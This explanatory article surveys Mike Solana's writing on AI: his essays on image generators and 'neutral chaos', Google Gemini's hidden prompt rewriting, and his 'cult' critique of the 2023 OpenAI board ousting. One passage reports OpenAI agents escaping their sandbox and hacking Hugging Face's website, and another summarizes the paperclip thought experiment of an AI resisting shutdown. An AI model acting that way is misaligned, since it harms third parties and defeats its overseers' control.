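# Mike Solana's Views on Artificial Intelligence and Existential Risk

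## Who is Mike Solana, and where has he set out his views on AI?

Mike Solana is an American writer and media executive. He is chief marketing officer of Founders Fund, the venture capital firm that Peter Thiel started with two partners in 2005. He also founded and edits Pirate Wires, a media company that covers technology, politics and culture. Since 2022 he has written there about artificial intelligence, including the argument that it could end humanity, and he has scorned many of the people who make that argument. His opinions on AI reach beyond Pirate Wires mainly because his readers include people who run and finance technology companies.

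### Career and politics

Solana graduated from Boston University with a degree in English in 2007. According to his Foundation for American Innovation biography, *Mike Solana*, he edited non-fiction at Penguin before he joined Founders Fund, and he wrote a novel, *Citizen Sim: Cradle of the Stars* (2014). He first worked on community and brand at the firm. Founders Fund now credits him with its podcast *Anatomy of Next*, its annual summit and Hereticon, which it calls "a conference for thoughtcrime". None of this work is technical, and his title is in marketing, so he comments on AI without special expertise in it.

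Hereticon is the best guide to how he thinks about unpopular ideas. After pandemic delays, it first met in Miami Beach in January 2022, with sessions on topics including geoengineering, UFOs, biohacking, sex work and parapsychology. In *Mike Solana Wants You To Commit Thoughtcrimes*, a May 2022 interview with Peter Suderman in the libertarian magazine Reason, Solana defined a thoughtcrime as either compelling data that nobody will look at or an opinion one is not supposed to share. He granted that many things go unsaid because they are bad or wrong. But he argued that every new and interesting idea also starts out as something people are not supposed to say, so a culture with no room for thoughtcrime stops growing. His example was the doctor in Wuhan who tried to raise the alarm about the coronavirus. By that standard, a warning about AI also deserves a hearing, however strange it sounds,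 though that doesn't mean it is right.

He became a libertarian in high school. In college he moved briefly to what he called "scary leftism", and then to anarcho-capitalism, the doctrine that markets should replace the state, which led him to meet Thiel. He later joined the board of the Lincoln Network, a technology policy group, according to the podcast notes for The Realignment's *Mike Solana Returns*. He is no longer an orthodox libertarian. He told Suderman that he worried about China's influence on American technology companies and about what would follow if the United States stopped policing the world. He also thought it dangerous that a handful of executives could shut a sitting president out of the internet, even if no law forbade it.

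One of these departures bears directly on AI. "At moments of real existential risk, I'm willing to sacrifice liberty," he said of nuclear war, shortly after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He added that governments rarely give back the powers they gain this way. It would be a stretch to read the remark as a view about AI, but it shows that he has no objection in principle to emergency restraint when the danger is great enough. Any dispute between him and people who want restraint on AI should therefore be largely about whether the danger is real.

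Solana said that technology's role is "to aid human existence" by doing more with less human labour. Others have called him a techno-optimist, someone who believes that technological progress is the main source of human welfare and should go faster. In *We Are the Media Now*, Solana (2024) declined the label but did not take it as an insult. He wrote that he values technology and business "at the conceptual level", that he criticises technology companies all the time, and that this looks odd only to people used to "'eat the rich' type decel shit".

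Solana's essay lists Apple, Google and Twitter among his targets, but his complaints about Apple and Google were largely about the politics of the staff or the product. In a Business Insider passage reproduced in Longreads' *Inside the Broletariat Revolution* (2024), Zoë Bernard reported that his publication's other adversaries included the public health official Anthony Fauci, diversity programmes, Disney, the head of the broadcaster NPR and, above all, San Francisco's liberal politicians.

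### The vocabulary of the AI risk debate

"Decel", short for "decelerationist", is a derisive word for someone who wants AI development to slow down or stop. Solana was using it by November 2023, when his essay on OpenAI replaced "racist" with "decel" in a well-known anti-racist slogan. "Doomer" is a mostly derisive word for someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. The two groups overlap, but someone who expects catastrophe may think a slowdown is hopeless, and someone who wants a slowdown may want it to protect jobs and have no fear of extinction.

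The worry is usually about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Most people who hold it are concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They also assume that alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend, is hard and may still be unsolved when AGI arrives.

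The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard illustration, in which a very capable machine has the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible. More paperclips require more metal and energy, so the machine has a reason to acquire both. It also has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, since it would then make no paperclips. Pursued far enough, this goal leads the machine to take everything people need to live, without any malice towards them. The example is meant to show that great ability does not guarantee good aims, though nobody expects this to happen with paperclips. Critics dispute its assumptions that the machine pursues one goal without limit and that it becomes too powerful to correct before the fault shows.

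Two communities did much to develop and popularize arguments about AI risk. The rationalists gathered around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing and the forum LessWrong, where many of these arguments took shape. Effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, funds much AI safety work. Their ideas have spread well beyond both groups. When the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless interviewed Yudkowsky, one of its hosts told listeners to skip the episode "if you're not ready for an existential crisis" and said the conversation had left him shaken.

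### Who pays, and what Founders Fund owns

Solana began Pirate Wires in the summer of 2020 as a newsletter alongside a podcast about the culture wars. He told Suderman he did it "probably because I'm allowed to do it", since Thiel lets the people who work for him do strange things. In *We Are the Media Now*, written around Independence Day 2024, Solana said he had raised a round of financing eighteen months earlier, around the start of 2023. He did not name the investors there, but other accounts name Founders Fund and Thiel as backers of the newsletter. Christopher Beam, who profiled Solana for The Atlantic in October 2024, raised the possibility that Silicon Valley money influences the coverage. Solana maintained that the company is fully independent.

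Pirate Wires also makes money from advertising and from subscriptions, which cost $20 a month or $120 a year. In a December 2024 story about the betting market Polymarket, it disclosed that Polymarket was an advertiser. Founders Fund has also invested in Polymarket. The subscribers may matter more than the investors here. In the 2024 essay, Solana asked rich people in technology to buy subscriptions, give them to friends and send him their scoops, arguing that his was the "value-aligned" outlet. A writer who depends on that audience has a reason to tell it what it likes to hear, whatever his employer owns.

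Solana's employer, Founders Fund, has invested in several AI companies. In April 2024 it listed among its investments OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; DeepMind, the laboratory that Google bought in 2014; Scale, which supplies training data; and Cognition, which makes a coding agent. The list also included the military contractors Palantir and Anduril, but not Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

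The OpenAI stake goes back at least a year further. TechCrunch's *OpenAI closes $300M share sale at $27B-29B valuation* cited a source who said that Founders Fund was investing alongside several other firms, and Reuters' *OpenAI closes $300 million funding round at $27 billion-$29 billion valuation* (2023) dates that report to 28 April 2023. A single unnamed source is weak evidence, but the firm's own list later confirmed the holding, though not its date. Founders Fund also joined OpenAI's $8.3 billion raise in August 2025, at a valuation of $300 billion, according to Smith (2025), in *OpenAI's latest funding round was so popular early investors were reportedly miffed*. The firm told investors at an annual meeting that it would concentrate on its biggest AI bets. The Information's *Founders Fund Shifts From Caution to Concentrated Bets on AI* lists OpenAI, the data centre builder Crusoe and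 the nuclear fuel company General Matter among them.

Founders Fund invested in Anthropic later, as one of five co-leads behind the two main investors in a $30 billion round that Anthropic (2026) announced on 12 February 2026, at a valuation of $380 billion. The firm is not among the investors listed in the next large round at either OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI (2026) announced $122 billion in March, and Anthropic's Series H announcement of May 2026 reported $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. This is not evidence that Founders Fund sold any shares, because a shareholder can skip a round and keep its stake. The firm also gains from Anthropic's growth through SpaceX, one of its oldest holdings, which now supplies Anthropic with computing capacity.

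How much of this reaches Solana personally is not public. Bloomberg's *Thiel's Founders Fund Raises $6 Billion in Its Largest-Ever Haul* (2026) reported that $1.5 billion of a new fund came from the firm's senior management and employees, including Thiel, but did not name anyone else who contributed. Solana still has a financial interest, because he draws a salary from a firm that would lose money if governments halted AI development.

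Solana's financial interest is a reason to check his arguments, but it does not refute them. If he says that a forecast of extinction rests on a bad inference, whether he is right does not depend on who owns shares in OpenAI. The same applies to the arguments of safety researchers who live on grants from effective altruists. Nor does his interest predict everything he might say. Since February 2026 his employer, Founders Fund, has also had a financial stake in Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees worried about the dangers of AI, whose fears he might be expected to mock. His claims about regulation and pauses need closer checking because the firm's financial interest is plainly on one side. So does his account of OpenAI's boardroom crisis, because Founders Fund had probably invested in OpenAI months before he wrote it.

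### The record, and how far to trust it

Solana's statements on AI span twelve years. In August 2014 he published an essay in Wired that blamed dystopian science fiction for making people afraid of technology. *Demonic* (Pirate Wires issue 78, September 2022) is about the then-new programs that make pictures from written prompts. Issue 87, *Chaos (A Future History of Artificial Intelligence)*, appears to date from early 2023 and discusses the future of AI and the alignment problem. *OpenAI, the Complete Story* (issue 108, 22 November 2023) covers the firing and return of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In 2026 he discussed the public's fear of AI in podcast remarks and posts on X.

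*We Are the Media Now* also discusses AI near its end. Solana doubted that AI would replace human writers, because readers want to know what people they trust think about other people. He said he had just cloned his own voice to read his essays aloud, and he expected the company to employ many more humans "and probably also robots", writing, "That isn't scary."

Solana's essays deserve the most weight because he signs them and they are long enough for him to give reasons and qualify them. But he likes to exaggerate, and because he is his own editor-in-chief, nobody above him is likely to cut an exaggeration. Pirate Wires (2026) lists subtitles that include "possibly a gateway to hell" for *Demonic* and "my army of shitposting clones" for *Chaos*. These phrases are not forecasts, but essays with such subtitles can still make serious claims. If he gives reasons for a claim and draws a consequence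 from it, he probably means it.

When Solana wrote in *Chaos* that "today's" AI was nowhere near able to end the world by accident, he was judging the systems of that time, so the sentence is not a verdict on the far more capable systems of 2026.

Interviews are looser than essays, but the interviewer can push back. Solana suggested to Suderman that a few technology companies might be able to get around people's constitutional rights. Suderman objected that a ban from a website violates no such right. Solana replied that nobody could realistically win the presidency without the big platforms, and complained that libertarians "always go back to the rules". He agreed only after this that Twitter's ban on Donald Trump had not violated the Constitution, and restated his point as one about danger. He should be held to that restated version. The printed interview is condensed, however, and podcast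 titles can mislead. The title of the Pomp Podcast's *Will A.I. Destroy The World?* suggests a debate on extinction, but the episode notes list AI as one topic among several, including COVID and crime.

Solana's posts on X are the weakest evidence of his considered views, because they are short, he often writes them in the middle of a quarrel, and a joke can look just like a declaration. Beam's profile, available in RealClearBooks' *The Most Opinionated Man in America* (2024), opens with a fair sample of his opinions in general: that building things is good, that fewer people should vote, that the moon should be a state, and that the Capitol rioters of January 2021 should have been shot. He later retracted the last one. A post can add to the evidence for a view he has argued at length in an essay, and may show that he still holds it, but a post without such support shows only what he was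 willing to say that day.

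## What does he think advanced AI will do to the world?

Solana expects AI to upend work, culture and government, with results no one chose. He worries more about the people who run the machines than about the machines themselves. He reached this view over two essays a few months apart, and in 2024 he applied it to Google's image generator.

### Image generators and a frozen culture

*Demonic*, which Pirate Wires published in September 2022, opens with the story of a Twitter user called Supercomposite, who searched an image generator for the picture least like a certain description. She got an odd but harmless result. When she searched for the opposite of that result, she got a haunted-looking woman with sunken eyes, and further searches turned up more figures like her. Solana asked whether everyone who shared the pictures had helped to release an evil spirit, then said he did not mean that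 AI had opened "a literal gateway to Hell". He argued that these programs already had a mythology of horrors after only a few months of popularity because people were both excited and afraid, and he thought they had reason to be both.

Solana himself was excited about AI's practical uses. He wanted to train a language model on everything he had written, feed it outlines and polish its drafts, so that ten or twelve hours of work would take one. He thought he could then run a media company from his bedroom with a couple of dozen "clones". He also thought AI would give other people skills they had never had. As a child he wrote comics and television scripts but knew no artists, and he thought a child in that position would now have AI as a collaborator.

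In *Chaos*, Solana returned to the scheme and called it a "steelman" use of the technology, meaning the strongest case for it. The investor Paul Graham had said he would never write with AI, because good writers don't express themselves in someone else's words. Solana asked whether the output of a model trained on his own essays would be someone else's words at all. He left the question open but was sure people would use such tools.

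He also conceded that it was unclear whether the companies were stealing from artists. Many engineers, he wrote, assume that all artists copy one another and that machines just do it better, but he replied that somebody must have made the originals. When the journalist Charlie Warzel illustrated an article with an AI-generated picture of the broadcaster Alex Jones, illustrators were angry that he had not paid one of them. Solana thought they had overlooked the worse problem of lifelike fakes of things that never happened.

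His main worry was what free images would do to culture. He argued that if anyone can have unlimited images on demand, the price of most images falls towards zero, and talented people will stay out of a trade in which a machine does adequate work for a thousandth of the cost. But the machine learned from people who earned good money making new things. Once such people stop entering the trade, the machine's output keeps growing while the human work it learned from gets older. Solana compared this to *The Matrix*, whose characters live in a simulation that replays 1999, and asked whether we were about to "trap our world in amber".

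The part about wages is plausible, but the conclusion about culture also assumes that people make new things mainly for money and that models can only recombine what they have absorbed. Solana's examples count against the first assumption. A comic writer who could never afford an artist can now finish a comic that would otherwise not exist. He also exempted fine art, whose value, he wrote, stopped tracking technical skill once the camera arrived. Painters responded to photography by painting differently, and illustrators might adapt to AI in a similar way, though probably far fewer of them would make a living.

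Solana's Pirate Wires essay was partly a reply to a complaint about one of his tweets. He had joked that technology marketing used to promise freedom from every physical constraint and now offered "what if we destroyed art at the conceptual level". A pseudonymous user called roon responded on 5 September 2022 that Solana was failing as a "tech propagandist", according to a copy of the essay. Solana answered that he cared about the technology's actual impact and had no interest in a positive spin. He said he was still unsure what to think about AI, praised the engineers, and advised everyone to "tread forward with some caution". Because Solana was the marketing chief of a venture capital firm, his caution is some evidence that his employer's investments did not dictate what he wrote.

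### "Neutral chaos"

*Chaos* is undated, but Solana mentions Josh Browder's plan for robot lawyers as that week's news, which points to January 2023. By then he had a firmer opinion. People had argued for half a century over whether AI would bring a robot heaven or a robot hell, and Solana now answered "neither". He argued that the AI of the day was too weak to bring about either by accident, and that nobody in the field had described a coherent plan for the technology beyond building it. He concluded that the world was heading for "neutral chaos", a massive disruption "to no particular end" that would be good for some people and bad for others.

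Solana cited Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist, on the weakness of current AI. In Solana's mocking paraphrase, Yudkowsky granted that ChatGPT was not AGI and that AGI was further off than he had thought, so we had "at least five years or so" before the killing began, but he insisted that we are still going to die. Solana made fun of that last claim but gave no argument against it.

The lack of an overall plan for AI proves less than Solana wanted. Nobody had an overall plan for electricity either, and the people who used it decided what it was for. The lack of a plan does support his more modest forecast that AI's effects will be uneven and hard to predict, since every new use of AI makes others possible.

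Solana thought science fiction had prepared people badly for advanced AI. His 2014 essay was about dystopian stories, but in *Chaos* he makes a complaint that applies to cheerful ones too, which is that writers change one technology and leave the rest of the world as it was. They imagine flying robots that shoot lasers at the poor, although a society that had mastered gravity and energy would have little reason to hoard anything. In *Ex Machina* an artificial woman kills her inventor and escapes, and in *Her* a disembodied AI helps a lonely man and then leaves with other AIs. Solana had long preferred *Her* as the more hopeful film, but now decided that the two had the same flaw. Both are only about whether the machine, like a person, will be nice or mean. In *Her* the hero still writes greeting cards for a living, although the AI in his pocket could write millions of them for almost nothing.

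He was just as hard on the people building the technology. He wrote that today's "techno optimists" had shown an "abject failure to produce a compelling vision of the future" in which advanced AI dominates, and that most of the companies had not even named a business goal, assuming that a breakthrough so valuable would somehow make them rich. This criticism sets him apart from the techno-optimists more clearly than his later refusal of the label. He admires people who build things, but he does not think that building something settles what it is for. Still, he had no vision of his own to offer. He said he could "only promise entertainment", not that the future would be good or bad.

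### Who controls the machines

The essay ends with its most serious claim, that AI is "a centralizing technology". Solana argues that powerful language models cost a great deal, so only a few people control them. He expects them to take over work that involves judgement in courts, schools, hospitals and online moderation. Each judgement will reflect values that somebody chose, but the public will see only a machine that looks impartial. Solana concludes that, with catastrophe still distant, the alignment that matters is "between the men who control the robots and the rest of us".

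His example of an AI judge shows how this would work. He welcomed Browder's robot lawyers, since good legal representation for everyone at almost no cost is "an obvious good". Then he imagined the same technology on the Supreme Court. An AI can learn to interpret the law only from earlier interpretations, so somebody has to decide which ones to give it. Solana saw no way to reconcile Antonin Scalia's originalism, which holds that the Constitution means what it meant when it was adopted, with what he called the "ad hoc" approach of Ketanji Brown Jackson. If the engineers choose Scalia's opinions, the machine will tend to rule as Scalia would have. The public knows who appointed a human justice and can read that justice's reasons, but it may never learn who chose an AI's training data, a situation Solana called "veiled moderation".

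Solana's point holds even if an AI could study every opinion ever written and argue from either philosophy on request. Somebody would still have to write the request, so the power would move from the person who picks the data to the person who writes the instructions.

The sums OpenAI and Anthropic raised in 2026 suggest that the claim about cost has also held up for the most capable models. That claim is compatible with *Demonic*, where AI lets one man in a bedroom do the work of a whole staff, if the use of AI spreads but ownership does not. The man could still do all that work, but the AI's owners would decide what it refuses to write.

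In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) similarly fears AI itself less than people who use it to oppress, hurt and kill others. Solana's worry in 2023 was milder. He wrote that the future was not one of robots killing humans, "or even people killing humans with robots", and added "(yet)" to both. He expected a small number of programmers to exert quiet influence.

### Google's Gemini as a test case

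A year later, in February 2024, he had an example when users found that Gemini, Google's AI model, would hardly ever draw white people, even when they asked for the American founding fathers. A note from Pirate Wires (2024) dates Solana's first essay on the affair to 21 February. In *Google's AI Is an Anti-White Lunatic*, Solana admitted that he had ignored the story at first because journalists so often trick chatbots into saying something shocking, and that he had suspected the screenshots were fake until he ran some queries himself. He guessed that Google was adding invisible instructions to each request.

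About a week later, in *Google's Culture of Fear*, Solana reported how the system worked, citing people close to the project. He wrote that Gemini passed each request for a picture to a smaller language model that existed only to rewrite it. Google had trained the smaller model on examples that a third model generated from several pages of diversity instructions. A request for "an auto mechanic" might become several requests, such as one for an Asian mechanic laughing in overalls and another for a black woman holding a wrench. The image generator checked the new wording against its safety rules, drew the pictures, and checked those too before sending them back. Users saw none of this except the word "diverse", which kept appearing in the answers.

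Solana's sources are anonymous, and only one of them supports the claim that diversity took up "probably half of our engineering hours". The fault itself is not in doubt, since Google temporarily withdrew Gemini's image generation (Fortune, 2024), but commentators disagree about what it meant. Wolfe (2024), in *AI Contracts Woke Mind Virus*, quoted Solana's line that Google had "erased white people from human history" and called it hardly an exaggeration. Another article in Reason described the fault as a clumsy correction of an older bias, citing a 2021 report that Google searches for phrases such as "beautiful skin" returned mostly white faces. That report counts against Solana's description of the bias Google feared as "hypothetical" and "as-of-yet undiscovered". He also came close to treating the answer people would most often give as the truth, which works for pictures of George Washington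 but fails on questions that most people get wrong.

Whatever Google's motive, the rewriting was veiled moderation as *Chaos* describes it. Google had changed people's requests to fit values they had not chosen, without telling them. Solana thought every AI company had the same problem, because the public doesn't know what the models learned from or what hidden instructions they follow.

His own reporting weakened the other half of the theory, the part about a few powerful men. "Nobody's in charge," he wrote of Google, and no one he spoke to could name a person responsible. The team had heard warnings about the problem before the launch and went ahead anyway. In *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024), former employees also blamed the company's culture. In December, Solana (2024) recalled that he had expected "out of control woke nonsense" but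 had mostly found a company whose staff felt unable to ship new products. A bureaucracy can exert this kind of hidden control, imposing values on millions of people without anyone quite deciding to.

Solana's main remedy was for new companies to keep challenging the old ones, since "the only thing scarier than five manipulative giant asshole robots, is one". He also had doubts about Microsoft controlling OpenAI. He described himself as strongly biased against regulation and thought senators had no idea what AI was. He suspected that Altman's calls for rules were an attempt at regulatory capture, in which big companies shape the rules to keep out small ones. Even so, he wanted some "ground floor norms" and considered two. He thought that having companies list the source material behind each answer would be hard and would help foreign competitors, but that there was "maybe something" in having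 them publish their hidden prompts. Competition suits his employer, a venture capital firm that makes its money from new companies, though a duty to publish hidden prompts would bind the firm's own companies too.

### Is extinction too far off to matter?

The argument in *Chaos* is weakest where it sets extinction aside. Solana wrote that even "our most ardent doomsayers" thought annihilation some way off, and concluded that the only alignment that matters is between people. But a distant danger can still matter. If alignment takes ten years to solve and the danger is ten years away, the work has to start now. A more charitable reading is that he meant the only alignment that mattered *in 2023*, when machines were weak and their owners already strong. His repeated "yet" suggests he half intended this, and it is a defensible view about priorities for as long as those conditions last.

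By September 2026, Solana's premise about what the worried people believed no longer held. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", and Franzen reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. These forecasts may be wrong, but they are the right evidence against a premise about what people believed. The worry also extends beyond the most ardent. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

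In 2026 OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from the sandbox meant to contain them and hacked the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) called it a tangible example of AI going rogue and doing what would be a crime if a person did it. The incident shows that a system can get past its makers' barriers and attack a third party, which the image generators and chatbots Solana was writing about could not have done. It does not show that the agents wanted power, and a break-in is still very far from extinction.

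Solana could reply that people built the agents and set up the sandbox, so it is still, in his phrase, "humans all the way down". Cal Newport, who considers superintelligence a fairy tale, argues similarly when he blames harm on reckless experiments by laboratories trying to build it. The reply is fair about blame, but Solana would be conceding that the people in charge of the machines did not fully control them, and his theory depends on their having full control.

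*Chaos* repeats the mistake he found in *Her*. It predicts a world with uses for AGI "in every field", yet a handful of programmers still guide the AGI from above. He assumes that machines with new abilities will stay as obedient as before. Alignment researchers are trying to secure that obedience, and they are not confident. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger agreed with Coxon and said that Anthropic had no plan yet.

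The two dangers are therefore compatible, and plenty of people worry about both. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that concentrated power is a separate concern from existential risk, though he questioned whether it makes sense to speak of controlling a superintelligence. Emad Mostaque, who founded the company behind Stable Diffusion, told Liron Shapira that he had feared AI would come to run the justice system, teach children and manage people's health under bad incentives, "leaving aside the existential threat". Solana lists nearly the same fears, and Mostaque did not think they made the larger danger go away. The dangers are also linked, because who owns the machines matters more if alignment succeeds. The owners would then have a tool that does whatever they want, and Solana's question about who watches them would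 become urgent.

The two worries lead to conflicting remedies. Solana's answer to concentrated power is more competitors. To someone who fears losing control of AI, that means more laboratories that might make a fatal mistake and more pressure on each of them to hurry. That person may prefer a few closely watched developers, which is the arrangement Solana trusts least. In his Gemini essays and his review of 2024, Solana does not address this conflict or return to the question of timing. Publishing the hidden prompts might appeal to both sides, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from leaving their sandbox.

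## Why does he call AI safety advocates a cult?

In November 2023 four members of OpenAI's board, two of whom had ties to effective altruism, dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Solana's essay on the affair, "OpenAI, the Complete Story", appeared in Pirate Wires on 22 November, as Altman was getting his job back. It contains his fullest case that people who fear AI behave like a religious cult. Much of the essay is abuse, but it also makes an argument about money, status and belief. Several of the people he wrote about have since testified under oath.

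### How Altman lost his job and got it back

OpenAI was unusual in that a nonprofit's board controlled a for-profit company. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* lists six directors at the time. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora; the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board".

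Brockman quit in solidarity. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, then replaced her with Emmett Shear, a founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, said it would hire Altman and Brockman, and more than 90% of employees threatened to leave. The directors gave in on 21 November, and Altman returned. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers.

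### Status without money

Directors usually share in their company's success, so they lose money if they wreck it, but Solana wrote that nobody on OpenAI's nonprofit board held equity in the for-profit company. "With no economic incentive in play, status dictates everything," he argued, and these directors wanted status only from effective altruists and rationalists, among whom Yudkowsky was the "atheist Pope". He said this circle had made a religion out of its fear of AGI, complete with "sacred blog posts" and a "Bad AI God". He concluded that a director could destroy OpenAI, lose nothing personally, and be admired for it by the only people whose opinion mattered to them.

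Solana was wrong about the equity. In sworn testimony on 1 October 2025, recorded in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever confirmed that he had a stake in OpenAI just before he left in 2024. He also said that on the day after the dismissal he had not worried about losing his equity. At least one of the four votes therefore seems to have come from someone with money to lose.

Solana is also too quick to conclude that people who aren't motivated by money must be motivated only by status. Unpaid people act from duty, conviction, loyalty or anger as well as vanity. If his reasoning were right, status would also explain everything Altman did, since Altman took no equity, a choice Solana admired as a clever way to look pure and attract talent.

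Solana offered little direct evidence about status. He reproduced Yudkowsky's first post about Altman's dismissal and asked whether it showed narcissism or influence over the board. When Yudkowsky later denied having any influence, Solana called the denial "suspicious". If a denial counts as evidence of influence, it is hard to see what Yudkowsky could have said to counter the claim. Solana gave no example of a director consulting Yudkowsky.

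### The conflicts of interest

Solana said that the directors had no economic motive, but he also accused at least three of them of conflicts of interest. These claims are in tension. He partly noticed this when he asked whether the people who swayed Sutskever had a "greedy or more nefarious motive" or sincerely belonged to a cult, but he left the question open.

Solana accused D'Angelo of having founded a product that competed with OpenAI's and that Altman had recently suggested would soon be irrelevant. D'Angelo turned out to matter more than Solana knew, since Sutskever testified that it was "most likely" D'Angelo who asked him to put his complaints about Altman in writing. But that testimony doesn't connect the request to D'Angelo's business, and Solana called D'Angelo the board's one "arguably sane" member. OpenAI kept him as a director even after it tightened its conflict-of-interest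 policy in 2024.

Solana described Toner and McCauley as "wed to Open Philanthropy", a foundation that makes grants on effective altruist principles. He said its funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was also a major investor in Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor. *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*, a Wall Street Journal interview republished by Kanebridge News, reported that Toner had once worked at Open Philanthropy, and that in 2021 she took over the OpenAI board seat of her former manager there, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky's wife co-founded Anthropic. This is a closer link than the one through Moskovitz, but it connects Toner's former manager to Anthropic and is not evidence that she stood to gain. Toner had also been distancing herself from effective altruism, so she fits poorly the description of someone who lived for its approval. Solana cited McCauley's seats on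 the boards of effective altruist and AI governance organizations, which show sympathy with the movement but no financial interest in Anthropic.

Solana's criticism of a paper that Toner co-wrote in October 2023 was better supported. He said she had "publicly attacked the company and championed Anthropic". The paper said that ChatGPT's launch had pushed other companies to hurry, and that Anthropic had avoided "stoking the flames of AI hype" by holding back its own chatbot. "Attacked" is too strong, but Sutskever, who voted with her a month later, testified that publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. At one point he had supported removing her from the board.

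Sutskever also said that on the weekend after the dismissal, the board discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, which would have helped Solana's case. He was "very unhappy" about the proposal and remembered the others as far more supportive, Toner most of all. In a post quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, she wrote that she had not made the call with Anthropic happen and that he was wrong about the others' support. Lopatto (2026) reported from a trial over OpenAI's future that the directors had also discussed making Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI. Toner testified that she had thought it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". Directors with ties to a competitor should be wary of handing it their company. But the talks are weak evidence of why the directors voted as they did, because they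 took place after the vote, when OpenAI was falling apart.

### Two damaging paraphrases

Citing The New York Times, Solana wrote that Toner had told an OpenAI executive that destroying the company "would fulfill her mission as a board member". Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, quotes the newspaper's wording: if the company was destroyed, "that could be consistent with its mission". The Journal's version is similar: "That would actually be consistent with the mission." In both versions, Toner was describing an outcome that the mission allowed and the board might have to accept, but Solana presented it as what she wanted.

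Toner's remark was defensible in principle but terribly timed. She told the Journal that she was answering a company lawyer who had tried to intimidate the directors into resigning, and that she meant the nonprofit's purpose did not depend on OpenAI's survival. Sutskever remembered executives telling the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and Toner replying even more bluntly than reported. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that in that week the answer was "definitely 'No'".

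Solana's nickname for Yudkowsky, "Bomb the Data Centers", refers to an article Yudkowsky wrote for TIME in March 2023. He was responding to an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, which he thought was far too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He also wanted a limit on the computing power anyone could use, lowered over time, and a record of every specialized chip sold. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of these chips, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also thought nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs, but later said he had not meant that anyone should use nuclear weapons first.

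The nickname leaves out the treaty and makes bombing sound like the main plan rather than a last resort. But it has some basis, because the proposal goes beyond holding governments to their promises: the country being bombed might never have signed the treaty. Whether the proposal is monstrous or merely grim depends on whether the data centre could really kill everyone.

### What came out about the board's reasons

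Solana thought the directors had set out "to save the world" from an evil machine. He also thought their hints of misconduct by Altman were invented, exaggerated or based on a misunderstanding. As evidence he quoted OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, who told staff that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's "financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". Solana summed up by saying that Altman had been "a bad texter". But if Lightcap was right, safety was not the reason either, which undercuts Solana's claim that the directors were trying to save the world. Shear, whom Solana called "a committed thoughtful AI doomer", had also written that the board did not remove Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

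The new directors commissioned a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm found that the old board dismissed Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of worries about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the old board had the right to dismiss him, but that his conduct did not require it. OpenAI released only a summary and had an interest in closing the matter, so the review is better evidence about the old board's motives than about Altman's honesty.

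Toner's account agrees with it on motive. After stepping down, she wrote, "We were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members*). In May 2024 she went further, saying that Altman had withheld information for years and was "in some cases outright lying to the board" (Fortune, 2024). She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had misinformed them about OpenAI's safety procedures. Taylor and Summers rejected her account, saying that they had found Altman forthcoming and that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months.

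Toner has a reputation to defend, but the complaint about Altman did not begin with her. She testified that one starting point was when Sutskever came to her with his own concerns. Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year" and had waited for a board that was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He sent the outside directors a 52-page memo alleging "a consistent pattern of lying". Solana had wondered whether the other directors deceived Sutskever with the language of effective altruism. This evidence suggests that Sutskever mostly persuaded them, and he said he had not spoken often with either Toner or McCauley that year.

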